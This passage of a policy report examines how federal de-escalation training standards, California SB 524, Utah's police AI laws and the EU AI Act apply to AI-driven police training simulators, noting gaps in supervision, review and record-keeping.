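| California SB 524 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| Utah's 2025 law | In force since 7 May 2025 | Probably, through the policy each agency must have |
| Utah's 2026 bill | Did not become law | None |
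| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | Probably, if the software grades officers |

The Justice Department's standards come closest to regulating simulators, although they never mention AI. Under the COPS Office's *National Standards for Law Enforcement De-escalation Training* (2026), a certified course must include scenarios that officers practise in person, with either role-players or extended reality (which includes virtual reality). Instructors must give immediate feedback. The R Street Institute counts 35 "musts" and 29 "shoulds" in the standards, and a course can be certified without meeting any of the "shoulds".

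An officer who practises alone with a headset would not meet the requirement for scenarios, because no instructor is present. The standards also recommend refresher sessions, which a course may deliver online or through extended reality, but they don't repeat the requirement for an instructor in those sessions. A department could therefore run a certified course with instructors and leave monthly headset practice unsupervised.

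The standards also set weak requirements for reviewers. A course provider must describe the crisis-response experts who helped develop the course, and these "may" include people with mental health conditions or disabilities. The standards only recommend videos and guest lectures by such people. They also only recommend a scoring rubric for scenarios, which leaves the accuracy of an automated judge almost entirely to the provider.

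Certification lasts three years, during which a vendor might replace the language model several times. The standards don't require a new review when that happens. The catalogue of certified courses was still empty just after the August launch, but providers have a strong reason to apply because the law behind the standards directs the department's money for this training to certified courses. Isaza and McManus (2026), in *The Implementation of LEDTA and the Value of a National Strategy*, describe the release as a federally vetted benchmark. The R Street Institute points out that federal forces such as the FBI are exempt.

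California's law does not cover training simulators because its definition of AI, as given in AGORA's *California SB 524*, is limited to systems that draft police report narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. A legal guide, *SB 524*, also notes that the law does not apply to every use of AI.

One of the law's rules would still be worth copying. Agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. The digital-rights group EFF supported the law partly because this rule lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote. An equivalent rule for simulators would require keeping the original audio and transcript with any score, so that an officer could challenge the score.

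The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is broader. It requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on employees' use of generative AI for agency work. The policy must list the permitted tools and tasks and explain why people should review what the software generates. An officer who talks to a simulated subject on duty is using generative AI at work, so the policy should cover that use. Counsel Stack's *Use of generative artificial intelligence by law enforcement* (2026) shows the requirement in the current state code.

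Under the same law, any "police report or other law enforcement record" written with AI help must include a disclaimer and a signed statement that the author has checked the text. The law does not define that phrase. An AI-written assessment in an officer's training file might count, and the supervisor who filed it would then have to certify its accuracy. No court seems to have considered the question.

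The 2026 bill, which would have made Utah agencies publish their policies, passed the Senate but not the House. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that the Senate voted 28 to 0 for the bill on 25 February and that the House returned it on 6 March.

How the EU's AI Act treats a simulator depends on what it is used for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating what people have learned in vocational training and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance. A simulator would probably fall under one of these if it grades recruits or reports officers' scores to a supervisor, but probably not if it only plays a character and leaves the assessment to an instructor. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so a developer who wants a simulator to detect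 anger in an officer's voice should take legal advice first.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties, for uses like these, to as late as December 2027. A European force buying a simulator should check which date now applies.

Departments' own policies could fill some of these gaps. Stateline reports that some agencies have adopted internal policies or guidance for particular vendors' products. Prosecutors, however, remain mainly concerned with police reports. In November 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported on an email from prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, to police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives. A simulator produces no narrative for a court, so prosecutors have little reason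 to ask how it was tested.
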